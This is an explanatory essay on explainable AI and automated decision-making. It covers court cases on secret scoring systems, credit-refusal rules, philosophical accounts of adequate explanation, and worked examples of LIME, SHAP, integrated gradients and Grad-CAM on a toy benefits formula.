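In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley says that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves but that somebody has to monitor whether they respect the constitution. Gaffley also thinks the case bears on AI systems generally. It does, but the judge could see what was wrong with the bank check because the rule was simple enough to read. A neural network that had learned from past cases to treat any deposit as income might have made the same mistakes without anyone being able to identify the rule.

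### Secret scores in court

Courts in the Netherlands and the United States have heard cases about systems whose operators kept their workings secret. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine records from different agencies and select people for fraud investigations, but refused to publish the risk model or the indicators. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The judges could not confirm the government's description of the technology. They also saw a risk of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods and nobody could rule out discrimination without seeing the model.

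The Supreme Court of Wisconsin required less explanation in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company would not reveal how it calculated the score, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process. The court disagreed, because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that include a score must also warn the judge, among other things, that the method is secret, that the score rests on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as too risky.

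Those warnings are a sort of global explanation, and they are sensible, but they gave Loomis no way to check whether the company had calculated his own score correctly.

Houston's school district rated teachers by their pupils' test results, using a private company's secret formula, and could dismiss them for low scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, which could be wrong because of anything from a typing error to a bug in the code. In the judge's view, a public body that can't use a secret method fairly should stop using it for such decisions, but the company doesn't have to disclose its formula. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

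The two American cases seem to differ mainly in how much else supported the decision. The judge who sentenced Loomis could also consider Loomis's criminal record and the facts of the offence, while a teacher facing dismissal over a score had only the score to dispute.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant can obtain the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score, but it may give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against them.

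The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 stating that a model's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

The official commentary on the rules also suggests ways to choose the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. These can give different answers. Take an invented lender with a pass mark of 75:

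| | Income | Credit history | Existing debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 12 | 18 | 50 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 25 | 20 | 75 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 28 | 27 | 100 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant falls furthest short on credit history (13 points, against 10 for income). Compared with all applicants, the biggest shortfall is income (25 points, against 16 for credit history). Both reasons are true of the same score, and the lender could lawfully put either first. Even though the formula is very simple, that choice would determine whether the notice leads the applicant to work on their credit history or look for a better-paid job.

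Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to give reasons for adverse decisions in lending and in other areas such as employment and housing. Companies would have had to explain how far the AI system had contributed to the decision, and to let people correct wrong data and appeal. The state postponed the law before it took effect. Darapaneni and colleagues report that the legislature has since re-enacted it as SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

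### What lawyers want and what the methods supply

None of these laws names a technical method, so a lender has to work out which one would satisfy them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to do this systematically for the AI Act. A legal expert on the team sorted the Act's requirements by who receives the explanation and what it must explain, such as a single output. The team then translated each requirement into demands on a method's faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and marked each demand as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. Finally, they ranked the methods by how well they could meet these demands.

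This helps rule out methods, but it can't show that an explanation is good enough, because the Act gives no figure for how faithful a method must be. The paper also acknowledges that legal explanations may go beyond accounts of causes, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

Lawyers have found the methods' output unsatisfactory. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of a credit decision in light of the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites a similar result from tax law, where lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike those they normally use.

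That paper draws the harshest conclusion, arguing that technical explanations give credit applicants nothing to act on, yet companies often rely on them as their only evidence of compliance. It says lenders should justify their decisions instead. This criticism is persuasive about what companies do but less fair to the law, at least in the EU, where the Court of Justice has already refused to accept an algorithm as an explanation and has tied the right to an explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision.

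Still, an explanation that meets the court's standard might not give the justifying reasons that Müller thinks a refused applicant wants. The benefits office could correctly tell its claimant that the shared bank account added 5 points. But many people share an account because they are poor or care for a relative. Methods that measure a feature's contribution to a score cannot establish whether the office may count that against them, because that depends on the law and its purposes.

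## What could make an explanation adequate?

European lenders have to give explanations that are "meaningful" or "clear", but these words don't specify how good an explanation must be. Philosophers who have tried to set a standard disagree about what an explanation is for. Some want it to let people understand the model. Others want it to suit whoever asked, to resemble the reasons a human official would give, or to show that the decision was right.

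### Understanding the model

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) holds that an explanation is good if it puts people in a position to understand why the model made its decision. To understand this, a person must accept some information about what caused the decision and be able to use it, for instance to work out what the model would have decided given a different input. Feeling that they understand is not enough. Understanding also comes in degrees. A student who learns Newton's mechanics gains some real understanding of why things fall, even though the theory is strictly false.

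Fleisher is replying to an objection that Boris Babic and three colleagues raised in *Science* in 2021. LIME, the post hoc method that could highlight words for Copenhagen's dispatchers, fits a simple weighted sum to the opaque model's outputs on cases similar to the one in question and reports the weights. But a neural network does not calculate that weighted sum, and the two sometimes give different outputs. Babic and the others concluded that people who read such explanations gain "ersatz understanding", learning little about the model while believing they understand it better.

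Fleisher accepts that post hoc explanations misrepresent the models they explain, but denies that this makes them inadequate. A simple model that always agreed with the opaque one could replace it, so every useful post hoc explanation will disagree with its model somewhere. Scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law treats a gas as if its molecules never interacted, yet it predicts the behaviour of many gases well. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. These false assumptions remove complications that would obscure the long-term benefit of returning favours.

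Fleisher thinks LIME has similar benefits. Its weighted sums are simple enough to read. Greying out part of an image shows that the part made no important difference. LIME also concentrates on small changes to the input, so it picks out the kind a loan applicant might be able to make.

The analogy is weakest in what it assumes the reader knows. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. A benefits claimant who receives a list of weights does not have that knowledge.

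Sullivan therefore asks when a simplification becomes a deception. In 2021 the Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. It had distorted a factor that affected the result, unlike the gas law's simplification, which hardly changes the result.

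For classifiers, Sullivan turns this difference into tests. One checks whether the simple model gives the same output as the opaque model for every input. Another, called elimination, removes the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. In the benefits office, an explanation that leaves out the shared bank account passes the elimination test, because the score without the account is 70, which still leads to an investigation.

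Sullivan concludes that LIME, a related method called SHAP, and counterfactual explanations all risk failing these standards. The evidence for elimination is indirect, since Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it. The methods may still be useful for some purposes. Advice on how to get a different decision can leave out the main reason for the original one, as long as the person knows the advice doesn't explain why the model decided as it did. An auditor could also use several methods together, much as chemists use incompatible models of the chemical bond. But somebody would have to decide what to do when the methods conflict, and several explanations can confuse ordinary users.

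Fleisher concedes that the methods often disagree and that successful uses may currently be rare, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. An explanation can simplify and still be adequate, but whoever sends it has to show that it left out nothing that would have changed the decision.

### Fit to the person who asks

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) lists several possible answers to the question of why a car is red, including that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that somebody painted it, and that the dealer had no other colour. A pupil in a physics lesson wants the first answer, while a friend who knows that the owner dislikes red wants the last.

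On this view, a reason becomes an explanation only for a particular person with a particular purpose. Besold and Uckelman set four criteria for explanations of automated decisions. An explanation must be something the recipient can understand and act on, be accurate enough, be truthful enough, and satisfy the recipient's "epistemic longing", or wish to know more. They do not say how much truth is enough, and they barely distinguish truth from accuracy. They also accept that no single answer is guaranteed to work for everyone, which makes the criteria hard to apply in an office that sends out thousands of letters.

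The philosophers Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson defended a similar view of medical AI in 2022, which they called explanatory pragmatism. They argued that an explanation is good to the extent that it lets its audience draw the inferences they need for the purpose at hand.

Carlos Zednik, another philosopher, tried to work out in advance what kind of explanation each person needs. According to *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021), his framework matches techniques such as heatmaps to six roles: creating a system, operating it, examining it, acting on its outputs, having one's data used by it, and being subject to its decisions. Zednik borrows the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it computes it, and which of its parts carry out the computation. A developer fixing a fault may need to know about the parts, while a person affected by a decision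 mostly wants to know which factors led to it.

An office can get more concrete guidance from research on how people explain things to each other, which the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Miller reports that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened *instead of* something else they have in mind, and they want one or two causes, not all of them. Which causes are relevant depends on the comparison. If the claimant with 75 points is compared with a neighbour who also moved but reported their income on time, the relevant cause is the late report. It is the move if the neighbour also reported late but had not moved.

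Kasirzadeh objects that meeting people's need for information is not enough. In one example, a model rejects Nora, a competent job candidate. If the model used gender, "because you are a woman" might be true, understandable and exactly what she asked for, but it would still be unacceptable. So judging an explanation means judging the values built into the system.

Kasirzadeh's framework of reasons, values and stakeholders lists six kinds of explanation for Nora's rejection. Three concern her features: which ones correlate with the outcome, which ones cause it, and how they compare with those of similar candidates. The other three concern the design: the training data, the mathematics of the model (including the goal its developers set), and the choice of measurable features to represent a person. Each involves value judgements that people can challenge. For instance, someone might argue that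 the model ignored how Nora had overcome hardship because nobody could quantify it. The framework gives ethicists and social scientists a role in such challenges. It works better as a checklist than as a test, because Kasirzadeh accepts that many cases need only some of the six kinds but gives no rule for choosing them.

Which explanations are acceptable also depends on the setting. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) imagines a doctor and a judge who both cite a person's postcode. The doctor can reasonably offer someone extra cancer screening because many people in the area fall ill. But a prisoner denied parole because many people in the area reoffend can reply that only their own conduct should matter.

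If adequacy depends on the recipient, an explanation might satisfy the recipient and still mislead them. Besold and Uckelman consider people who believed that thunder was Zeus throwing his thunderbolt. The explanation satisfied them and told them what to do next, such as make a sacrifice, but it was poor because it was so far from the truth. The truth criterion is supposed to rule out such cases, but a recipient who can't inspect the model can't apply it.

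Some organisations have little incentive to correct this. Sullivan notes that if Amazon explains its recommendations to make customers trust it, the best explanation is whichever raises trust, faithful or not. Explanations can also deceive unintentionally. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed in a user study that output can follow recommended practice for explanations and still deceive people. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) attributes deceptive explanations partly to technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities.

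Faithfulness alone is not enough either. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations in fake-review detection, warns that users may experience faithful explanations as opaque or arbitrary. An office should therefore ask recipients whether a letter answered their question, and separately have someone with access to the model check whether the answer was true.

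### Reasons in everyday terms

A council that bans tall buildings can explain its decision by saying that it wants to preserve local recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to protect them. It does not need to describe what happened in its members' brains. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that a machine's decision can often be explained in the same way.

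The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To predict a chess computer's next move, one could calculate the flow of electrons inside it or work through its program. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

Zerilli explains a neural network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in terms of its "beliefs" and "aims". Its "beliefs" are the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, such as that a very serious offence by someone over 21 means high risk. Its "aim" is to assign risk scores. For Zerilli, such an explanation is good enough for assessing a decision if it is brief and lets people predict the network's outputs at least as well as officials' stated reasons let them predict what officials do. A prisoner who learned that the network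 "believed" Hispanic people to be more dangerous would have enough information to challenge the score.

Zerilli says that such an explanation does not have to describe anything in the model, as long as it makes prediction easier. The belief may correspond to something inside the network, or it may only summarise a pattern in the network's behaviour.

Zerilli discusses a model that never receives a prisoner's race but uses age and criminal record, which are correlated with it. An explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because the correlation is real. It would be useful to someone investigating discrimination, but it would be false as an answer to the prisoner. A lender who gave a similar answer would presumably breach the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles "actually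 applied".

Zerilli also argues that people should not demand more of machines than of officials, since nobody knows how closely a judge's stated reasons match the judge's actual thinking. This is a fair point, but people can question an official who gives a reason and hold the official to it in the next similar case. An explanation that attributes beliefs to a network does not commit the network to anything, because somebody else wrote it.

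Good predictions may also be harder to get than Zerilli suggests. To show that a few beliefs can be enough, Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. They showed that two variables, age and number of previous convictions, predict reoffending about as accurately as an American risk tool that uses 137 variables. But two equally accurate models can still disagree about many individual prisoners, so the two variables may not reliably predict the tool's output.

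### Showing that the decision was right

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people subject to a decision need a justification more than an explanation. It borrows the distinction between *motivating* and *normative* reasons from the philosophy of action. In its example, John fears he has caught a disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. A justification requires normative reasons, which show that an action was right regardless of what moved the person to do it.

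According to Babic and colleagues, post hoc methods are meant to supply motivating reasons but can't, because they describe a stand-in for the model. They don't supply good normative reasons either, since a technical procedure for approximating a model does not reliably track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues would prefer that people give normative reasons directly. They compare this to an appeal court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what actually motivated the judge.

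Suppose Tom is low in the queue for a donated kidney. An adequate explanation of his place might compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years he could expect to gain with those of other patients, and rule out any role for race. Babic and colleagues propose that a system is justifiable if the ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms is acceptable enough. That case would be hard to make if 50 older white patients in poor health were all ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health, even if people understood how the system worked. A simple formula that marked patients down for driving a red sports car would be transparent but still indefensible. Babic and colleagues add that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

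In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) is more optimistic about the technical methods. Peters writes about AI in science and argues that explainable AI can give public justifying reasons for an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty is inevitable in any empirical science.

A more serious objection is that the two kinds of reason may not be fully separate. Fleisher argues that if a bank tells an applicant their income was too low, this counts as the moral reason for the refusal only if low income actually caused it. Otherwise the bank is giving a respectable reason for a decision it made on other grounds. Appeal courts also consider the actual cause of a decision, at least in extreme cases. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of a bribe would be relevant.

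Looking at outcomes across many people would expose some of these cases. In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, a service treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. White patients may be sicker, or the service may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients. To find out which, the service needs to know how often its assessments are wrong for each group, though perhaps not how a model calculates them. These group comparisons would not help a patient who was refused treatment because someone entered the wrong temperature.

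### One sentence to the claimant

Suppose the benefits office writes to the claimant with 75 points, "We are investigating your claim because you reported your income late." These are all the scores its formula can produce, with the higher number in each pair for people who share a bank account:

| | Reported on time | Reported late |
|---|---|---|
| Has not moved recently | 10 or 15 | 20 or 25 |
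| Has moved recently | 30 or 35 | 70 or 75 |

The sentence does not adequately explain the model because it leaves out the claimant's recent move. Without the move, the claimant's score would have been 25. A claimant who believed the letter would expect the office to investigate everyone who reports income late, and would be wrong about all the late reporters who had not moved. "Because you recently moved and reported your income late" would be adequate, even though it omits the bank account.

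The original sentence could be an adequate explanation for this claimant. It is short and correctly gives the late report as the deciding factor, and a claimant who had reported on time would know what to dispute. But it would not help a claimant who wants to argue that moving house should not count against anyone, and an auditor would learn very little from it.

Zerilli's test depends on how well an explanation predicts decisions. An everyday explanation would be that the office believes late reports are a sign of overpayment and wants to check them. This correctly predicts what happens to everyone who reported on time and to late reporters who moved, so whether it passes depends on how many late reporters did not move. If the explanation also mentioned the move, it would predict every decision, even though the formula contains nothing resembling a belief.

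Babic and colleagues would care more about whether the investigation is justified than about what the letter reveals about the formula. Claimants are supposed to report on time, so lateness at least looks like a fair reason for a check. The office would still have to defend investigating a group whose claims are sound three times out of four. Mentioning the move would make the letter more faithful but the investigation harder to defend, because moving house breaks no rule. An office that cared mainly about appearing fair would therefore have a good reason to leave the move out.

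## How do saliency maps and feature scores explain a classification?

If the benefits office used a feature attribution method, the claimant with 75 points would see a number for the change of address even if the office preferred not to mention it. Using such a method still involves choices, even though it seems to take away the office's choice of what to disclose.

Anyone can read the benefits formula, which makes it a good test of these methods:

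score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB + 5C

A is the change of address, B is the late income report and C is the shared bank account. A claimant gets the 30 points only for having both A and B, so there is no obvious way to divide those points between the two features. The methods differ mostly in how they divide them.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, whose weighted sums Fleisher compares to the ideal gas law. It has five steps:

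1. Break the case into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make variants by removing parts at random. In an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the opaque model on each variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the more the variant differs from the original.
5. Find the weighted sum, using only a few of the parts, that best matches the recorded outputs.

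"Best" in the last step means the smallest total of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all variants z, where f is the opaque model, g is the weighted sum and π(z) is the weight from step 4.

The claimant's three features allow only eight variants, so LIME can try them all. If each removed feature divides a variant's weight by four, the best fit is −9.2 + 44A + 34B + 5C. This gives the claimant 73.8 points, close to the true 75. It gives someone with none of the features −9.2 points when the true score is 10, but that variant has so little weight that the error barely affects the fit. If all eight variants had equal weight, the coefficients for A, B and C would be 35, 25 and 5, and nothing about the claimant determines how quickly the weights should fall.

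LIME can reveal serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that labelled newsgroup posts as atheist or Christian and was right about 94% of held-out posts. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were atheist. The classifier was right only 57.3% of the time on web pages about the same subjects.

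The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches can't explain this label, because the whole image is sepia. If the model's output changes in a complicated way even among very similar cases, there may also be no weighted sum that describes it well.

### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) object that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and divides among them the difference between the case's score and a starting score.

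SHAP starts with a comparison claimant who has none of the three features and scores 10. It switches the features to the real claimant's values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the score. The credit depends on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages the credit over all possible orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 40 | 5 |
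| A, C, B | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | **35** | **25** | **5** |

Whichever of A and B comes second gets the 30 shared points, so each gets 15 on average. The three values add up to 65, the difference between 75 and 10.

The general formula for the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

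n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the claimant's values and the rest have the comparison claimant's. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For A, the possible sets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, so the sum is 20 × 1/3 + 50 × 1/6 + 20 × 1/6 + 50 × 1/3 = 35.

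Even 20 features produce more than a million sets to score, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights in step 4.

They also proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions and the starting score must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its value must not fall. LIME's fit of 73.8 for a claimant who scored 75 fails the first condition. The proof applies to a given v, however, and v depends on the comparison claimant.

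### Compared with whom?

Suppose the comparison claimant has now recently moved but has neither of the other features, and so scores 30. The real claimant has also moved, so switching A changes nothing. Switching B adds 40 points, whatever order the features are switched in.

| Comparison claimant | Starting score | A (moved) | B (late report) | C (shared account) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
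| Has none of the features | 10 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 75 |
| Has only moved | 30 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 75 |

The change of address mattered most according to the first row and not at all according to the second. Both rows are correct because each is the answer to a different question, much as different neighbours made different causes relevant in Miller's account of everyday explanation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) demonstrates the same effect with a model that multiplies two features. The office's decision, unlike its score, works this way, because only claimants with both a late report and a move reach 50 points. If the claimant is compared with someone who has neither, each feature gets half the credit for the investigation, but if the comparison is with someone who has moved, the late report gets all of it. The shared account gets no credit in either case, although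 it added 5 points to the score.

In practice, SHAP usually compares a case with a whole group. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that the common version of the method gives the average of the results from comparing the case with each member. If half the group had none of the features and half had only moved, the change of address would get 17.5 points, although no single comparison would give that score. Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average contribution close to zero because its positive and negative values cancelled out, yet it was the largest contribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

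One recommendation for feature scores is to choose a comparison group that fits the question. Someone who wants to know why an essay got a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the class. This was tested on a model that gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28 for the risk of default, which was high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to two decimal places. Compared only with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons.

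*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of personal data rarely contain a neutral comparison, so an office probably cannot avoid the choice by finding one. Neither an applicant with zero income nor one with the average income is neutral. The office could therefore compare applicants who have moved only with others who have moved, and the change of address would disappear from every letter without anyone stating a false number. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the comparison along with the result. Claimants need this information at least as much, and should ideally be able to ask for a different comparison.

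### Filling in the missing features

Another choice is how to treat features that usually go together. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. Nine in ten applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who is a good lifter, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it gives his sex and his lifting ability a score of 0.05 each, even though the model ignores lifting ability.

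This happens because the original definition fills in a missing feature from applicants who share the known ones. Anyone who learns that an applicant is a good lifter can infer that he is a man, so lifting gets credit for that information. The alternative fills in the missing feature from all applicants, whether or not they share the known ones. Sex then gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0.

Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Sarpong and Commey report that some prefer the second because the first confuses association with causation, while others object that the second tests the model on people who don't exist, such as a woman who is a good lifter in this example. A model's output for such people may be strange. But the second approach seems better for telling people why they were rejected, because a feature the model ignores can't be a reason. The CFPB, the American consumer finance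 regulator, takes a similar position in its commentary on the credit rules, which requires a lender's reasons to describe factors "actually considered or scored".

### What the numbers leave out

Shapley values divide up a score but do not show which features were enough to cross the threshold. The change of address has the largest value in the first comparison, but a claimant who had only moved would score 30 and face no investigation. The values can also mislead about which features were necessary. With an on-time report, the claimant would have scored 35 instead of 75, because the shared 30 points would have gone as well. Subtracting only the late report's value of 25 gives 50, which wrongly suggests that the claimant would still have been investigated.

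Feature scores are also a poor guide to what a person should change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) describes a model that subtracts the square of one feature from the score. A person whose value for that feature is 4 loses 16 points. If other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, they lose 13 on average, and the feature's Shapley value for this person is −3. If the others range evenly from 2 to 8, they lose 28 on average, and the Shapley value becomes +12. Raising the feature lowers the person's score in both cases, but a reader could easily take +12 as advice to raise it.

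As with the wildfire forecasts, the scores do not identify real-world causes. The formula would give the change of address 35 points whether people who move make more mistakes on their forms or the office sends letters to their old address. The scores also do not establish whether it is fair for the office to count a change of address, and a small score is not evidence of fairness when a different comparison could have made it large.

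A reader also learns little from one claimant's values about how the model treats other people. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that SHAP and gradient explanations give no information about a model's other predictions unless the reader already knows that the model is fairly simple.

### How heatmaps are made

An image has too many pixels for a table of values, so saliency methods colour each pixel according to its value. The maps look alike, but the colours represent different quantities in different methods.

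| Method | What a bright spot means |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | A small change to this pixel would change the score a lot |
| Integrated gradients | This pixel accounts for much of the difference in score between the image and a comparison image |
| Grad-CAM | This area contains patterns that tend to raise the score for the chosen category |

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew the first kind. They calculated the gradient of a category's score, which is how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. They ignored the gradient's sign and, in colour images, kept the largest of the three colour channels' gradients at each pixel. Samek and Müller point out that a gradient explains a *change* in the prediction, not the prediction itself. For the benefits claimant, the gradients of A, B and C are 50, 40 and 5. They add up to 95 because A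 and B each get full credit for the 30 shared points.

Gradients can also miss a feature completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-input model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a comparison image, usually all black, and changes it gradually into the real one. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

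IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the score, x the image, x′ the comparison image, and α runs from 0 (the comparison) to 1 (the image). Usually 20 to 300 steps are enough. The results add up to the difference between the two images' scores, as Shapley values do. If the comparison is a claimant with none of the features, the results are also 35, 25 and 5.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can assign credit differently. If a score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective", but they argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness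 claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

The map also depends on the choice of comparison image. A pixel that is black in both images gets a score of zero because it has not changed. In a chest X-ray, where air looks black, the map could leave out a dark area even if the network relied on its darkness.

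Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with larger areas. The later layers of many image classifiers contain feature maps, which are small grids showing how strongly some learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the category's score would change with each cell of a feature map, and averages this over the map to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

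heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight. If two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their strengths are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell that contains only the second pattern has a negative sum, which the method replaces with zero, so the viewer can't tell evidence against the category from no evidence. The grid had only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and the method enlarges it to fit the image.

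### Where the model looked, and what it found

All three kinds of map show where the model was sensitive but not what it found there, so the viewer has to guess, as with the rubble and the shadow in the satellite images. Selvaraju and colleagues admit that a Grad-CAM map can pick out a cat without making clear why the network called it a "tiger cat". They add a finer map that brings out the stripes and pointed ears, but the viewer still has to decide which of these mattered. Samek and Müller note that a heatmap also does not show whether the highlighted parts matter separately or only together. In a map of the benefits claimant's features, for example, the colours for A and B would not show the 30 shared points.

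Viewers can sometimes guess well enough from the highlighted parts of an image what a classifier is using. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing the patches highlighted by LIME, 12 students suggested that the classifier might be using snow, and afterward 25 did.

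But the classifier also predicted "wolf" when the picture had only a light background at the bottom. The highlighted patches would look the same whether it had learned to recognise snow or just brightness. To find out which, someone would have to test it on other pictures, such as a husky on pale sand.

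## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

A photograph of a husky on pale sand could test one guess about the wolf classifier. Testing whether an explanation method is faithful in general is harder, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare its results with. Anyone who already knew how a neural network reached its output would not need the method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the true importance of each feature is typically unavailable in real applications.

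Publishing the formula does not fully settle whether an explanation is true to the model. Everyone can read the benefits formula, yet the change of address contributed either 35 points or none, depending on which claimant is used for comparison. Researchers therefore test whether an explanation behaves as a faithful one should, for example whether it changes when the model changes.

### Deleting the highlighted features

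If a feature drove the output, deleting it should change the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two common versions of this test. Comprehensiveness measures how far the classifier's score falls when the tester deletes the features the explanation names, so a large fall is a good sign. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the tester keeps only those features, so a small fall is a good sign.

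The two tests can rank explanations differently. Suppose the benefits office adopts a new formula that adds 30 points for a late form, a late payslip or both, and 20 points for a recent change of address. A claimant with all three features scores 50.

| The explanation names | Fall after deleting this feature | Fall after keeping only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| The late form | 0 | 20 |
| The change of address | 20 | 30 |

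The change of address ranks higher on comprehensiveness, and the late form ranks higher on sufficiency. Deleting the late form does not change the score, because the late payslip still earns the 30 points. Similarly, if a network can recognise a dog by either its ears or its snout, deleting the ears might not lower the score even though the network used them.

Deleting part of an image usually means covering it with grey, and the training data may not include any pictures with grey blocks. The network's score might then fall because the altered picture is unlike anything it was trained on, even if the covered part did not matter.

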